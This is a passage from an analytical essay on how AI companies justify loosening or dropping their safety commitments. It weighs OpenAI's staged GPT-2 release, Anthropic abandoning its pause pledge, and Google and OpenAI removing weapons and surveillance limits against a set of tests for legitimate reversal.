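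The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said withholding it would limit who did so at first and give people more time to discuss the risks. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

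| 2019 | Largest version released | Some of the evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and only slightly more convincing text than the previous version |

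Four research organizations studied GPT-2 for OpenAI, and some of their findings were reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI said some of the research had made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still planned to release the full version within a few months, but said its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

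By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then published a full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. They said two master's students with no experience in language modeling could reproduce many of OpenAI's results for about $50,000 in computing. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them made detection harder. When OpenAI released its own full model in November, it said that larger models had come out since August, and that it had kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release.

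OpenAI does fairly well on the tests. Its reasons concerned the danger of releasing the model, and it published findings that weakened its case. Replication wasn't a surprise, but OpenAI had discussed it from the start and in May listed its likelihood among the factors in its decisions. However, it never said what result would stop the release. It also relied partly on comparing each version with the one before. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The last increase looks small, but if a company judges only the latest increase, small ones can add up to a large one.

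Critics attacked the original restraint more than its removal. EFF, a digital rights group, objected in February that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had let journalists use the full model while denying access to academics. It also objected that OpenAI had given no date or plan for a final release, which staged release partly addressed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model as a way to take misuse seriously.

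Some people suspected that OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 as a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). The eventual release couldn't show whether they were right, because OpenAI was giving the model away and had no sales to lose by waiting. An opportunistic company might have followed the same careful process for the attention. The episode is therefore a good model of how to lift a restraint, but weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if a restraint cost it money.

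In a 2025 post, OpenAI argued that its concerns about GPT-2 had been overblown. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of the May 2019 update, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. Brundage had a point, since the absence of harm doesn't show that waiting was a mistake. OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 how the tests would turn out, and the harm might have been greater if good alternatives and detectors had not appeared by November. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release, later compared the problem to financial trading, in which you can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a comparable model for about $20.

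Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 invited comparisons with GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had much better evidence of danger, including thousands of serious software flaws the model had found. In April Anthropic also described its plan for lifting the restriction, which was to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making models of this class widely available. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that the company had merely "tacked some guardrails on" and had played the media. Because Anthropic had described its plan in advance, critics could ask the more precise question of whether the safeguards had worked on the Opus model and were strong enough for the new one.

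### The cases compared

The table applies the six tests to GPT-2 and to each of the earlier cases. The last row is for contrast and shows a case in which Anthropic kept a restraint.

| Case | New reason? | Bears on purpose? | Exit conditions stated? | Announced before needed? | Comparable replacement? | Also tightens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2, 2019 | Partly | Yes | Partly, from May | Yes | Little cost to replace | No clear example |
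| Anthropic releases leading models, 2024 (promise disputed) | Partly: a race had begun | Partly | None published | No | Disputed: the 2023 scaling policy | Yes: withheld Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI deletes its military ban, 2024 | None shown | DARPA work: yes. Readability: no | No | No | No, only a narrower ban | Yes, after public pressure |
| Google drops its pledge, 2025 | Weapons: partly. Surveillance: none given | Weapons: yes. Surveillance: weakly | No | Partly: didn't mention the deletion | No | One example: left the drone contest |
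| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, 2025 | No | Misuse: yes. Accidents: weakly | Not in 2023; the clause adds some | Yes | Partly: disclosure and a minimum standard | Yes: stricter cybersecurity threshold |
| Google DeepMind weighs rivals' safeguards | No | Misuse: yes | Only vague ones | Published, but its use may stay private | Unclear | Probably: critics found the framework better overall |
| Meta weakens a pause pledge | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | More detailed framework |
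| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, 2026 | Disputed | Mostly | Yes, but they had not been met | Yes | Partly: reports and a roadmap | Yes: later training delay |
| Anthropic keeps two limits, 2026 | No reversal | No reversal | Autonomous weapons: yes. Surveillance: only implied | No reversal | No reversal | Yes: later training delay |

OpenAI's deletion of its military ban is the hardest to justify, because the company could have exempted cybersecurity work instead and didn't announce the change. Google's removal of its surveillance promise is almost as hard to justify, but the company had a plausible reason to loosen its weapons ban after Russia invaded Ukraine. People who judge Google's revision as a single decision tend to miss this difference.

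Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is the hardest to classify. Karnofsky described it mainly as a correction of design flaws, and wrote that neither a sudden rise in risk nor recent political news had prompted it. A flaw that a company discovers by trying to follow its own policy can be a new reason to change the policy, even if nothing outside the company has changed. The ambiguity of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities was probably such a flaw, since the company discovered it only by running the tests.

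The political disappointment was also partly new. Karnofsky says companies adopted these policies shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI, when strict regulation looked more likely than at almost any other time. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like by 2026.

The security problem was much easier to foresee. Oliver Habryka says he repeatedly warned that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees told him to defer to the company's security experts. Karnofsky himself had thought such protection would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the standard anyway, because he thought companies could start working toward it and figure something out later if regulation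 didn't come. So on security, at least, Anthropic can't say it learned something nobody could have known in 2023.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons is the pressure on staff not to call a model dangerous, which is close to the temptation the promise was meant to resist. That pressure was predictable in 2023, and on Holton's account its strength alone can't justify dropping the promise. But a promise that leads a company to misjudge the danger can defeat its own purpose, and a sincere company might drop it for that reason. It might instead keep the promise and let outsiders judge the danger.

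Anthropic also had an exit condition, its competitor clause, but removed the promise without waiting for the clause to apply. This counts against the company on the question of stated conditions, though the alternative was to go on advertising a promise its leaders no longer expected to keep.

Outsiders couldn't find a reason for every change, even with a public change log. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and its references to cyber operations, without explanation. They suggested that Anthropic might no longer think these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. The company also added a category for sabotage by AI models and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

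Across the cases, companies most often cite competition as their reason for reversing a restraint, but they rarely made it an exit condition when they adopted the restraint. They could have planned for competition from the start, but their promises would then have sounded less impressive.

The cases differ most in how the companies disclosed the change. Anthropic explained its decision at length, Google omitted the important deletion from its announcement, and OpenAI discussed the change to its ban only after reporters noticed it. These differences are easier to establish than the quality of the companies' reasons, because anyone can compare the dates and documents. They are better evidence of a company's candor than of its willingness to give up a large profit for safety.

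Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested a simpler rule after Anthropic dropped its commitment. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something safe and expensive in the future had always backed out, except for Demis Hassabis's conduct in selling DeepMind. Six months later, OpenAI halted its largest training run for Astra, which is a partial counterexample. Even a rule that predicts reversals well can't be used to tell a company that is correcting a mistake from one that has merely become less willing to keep its promise.

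### Reasons written to pass the tests

A company that knows these tests could have its skilled communications staff write the next announcement to pass them. It could describe an old worry as a recent discovery, explain how the change serves safety, publish the explanation two weeks early and attach a list of new commitments.

Some of these tests are easier to game than others. A company can very easily write an argument about the purpose of a restraint. Claims about new information are harder to fake if the company left records, because outsiders can compare the claims with what its leaders said when they adopted the restraint. Habryka and others could do this for Anthropic using comments that employees had made in 2023. A company can't add exit conditions to an old promise after the fact. It also can't fake a burdensome replacement without bearing the burden, at least while anyone is watching.

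Companies could respond by attaching broad exit conditions to every new promise. That would help them pass one test later, but it would make the promise less impressive at the start. If a company writes that it will pause unless doing so harms its competitive position, nobody should give it much credit for the promise, so observers would have less credit to take back after a reversal.

Self-deception is harder to detect than spin, because leaders who have talked themselves into an argument will present it sincerely, and their private messages will match their public ones. Observers can look for people who accept the argument without gaining anything from it. Williams and Freund supported Anthropic's revision, and even Habryka agreed that the old policy had to be dropped. Their agreement is better evidence that the decision was right than another essay by an employee would be. It still doesn't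 show why Anthropic made the decision, since the company could have made the right one for selfish reasons.

The timing of a series of reversals can help distinguish justified updating from abandonment. If a company keeps finding flaws in its restraints just before they become burdensome, and rarely finds any in restraints that place no burden on it, the findings probably depend on the burden. One badly timed change, such as Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, could be a coincidence, but a long run of them would be much harder to explain that way.

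### When the reversal is right but the promise was wrong

People who argue about reversals often answer different questions. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that critics of Anthropic's new policy spoke mostly about broken promises, while its defenders spoke mostly about consequences. Habryka replied that both were right.

Suppose you promise to drive a friend to the airport and your child falls seriously ill that morning. You should stay with your child, but you should also call your friend as soon as possible and perhaps pay for a taxi. If your child was already ill when you made the promise, you still shouldn't go, but your friend can also blame you for promising, because a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't excuse carelessness in making it.

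People rely on a company's promise in a way they may not rely on a private resolution, such as a plan to stop smoking. When an AI company drops a safety promise, some people have already accepted jobs, defended the company in public or argued for voluntary rules because of it. We can use Holton's account to judge whether dropping the promise was weak-willed, but not to work out what the company owes those people.

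When a company breaks a promise for a reason it could have foreseen, it may never have intended to keep the promise once it became burdensome, or it may have meant the promise and failed to think it through. The second explanation fits the evidence about Anthropic's staff better. Many of them seem to have believed what they told Habryka, and they defended the security goals against someone who told them the goals were impossible. That makes the original promise look more like overconfidence than deception, but it was still a serious fault because they had heard the objection and dismissed it.

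Karnofsky would place some of the blame on how people react to such changes. He had always expected the policy to change, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonorable. He also worries that harsh reactions make companies afraid to admit mistakes. Critics can reduce this danger by criticizing the original promise and any delay in correcting it, rather than the admission.

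Google and OpenAI, by contrast, deserve more criticism for reversing their promises than for making them. Google did nothing wrong by promising in 2018 to avoid surveillance that violates international norms, and it could have kept that promise. It was wrong to drop it without giving a specific reason. OpenAI's military ban was too vague from the start, but deleting it was the worse fault.

OpenAI deserves little blame of either kind for releasing GPT-2. It had described withholding the model as an experiment that might be wrong, so nobody had much reason to expect the restraint to last. In November 2026, Amodei also used the word "experiment" for Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models in capabilities research. If Anthropic later shortens the wait because it turns out not to help, people will have less cause to feel misled than they did about the pause, but until then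 they also have less reason to count on the wait.
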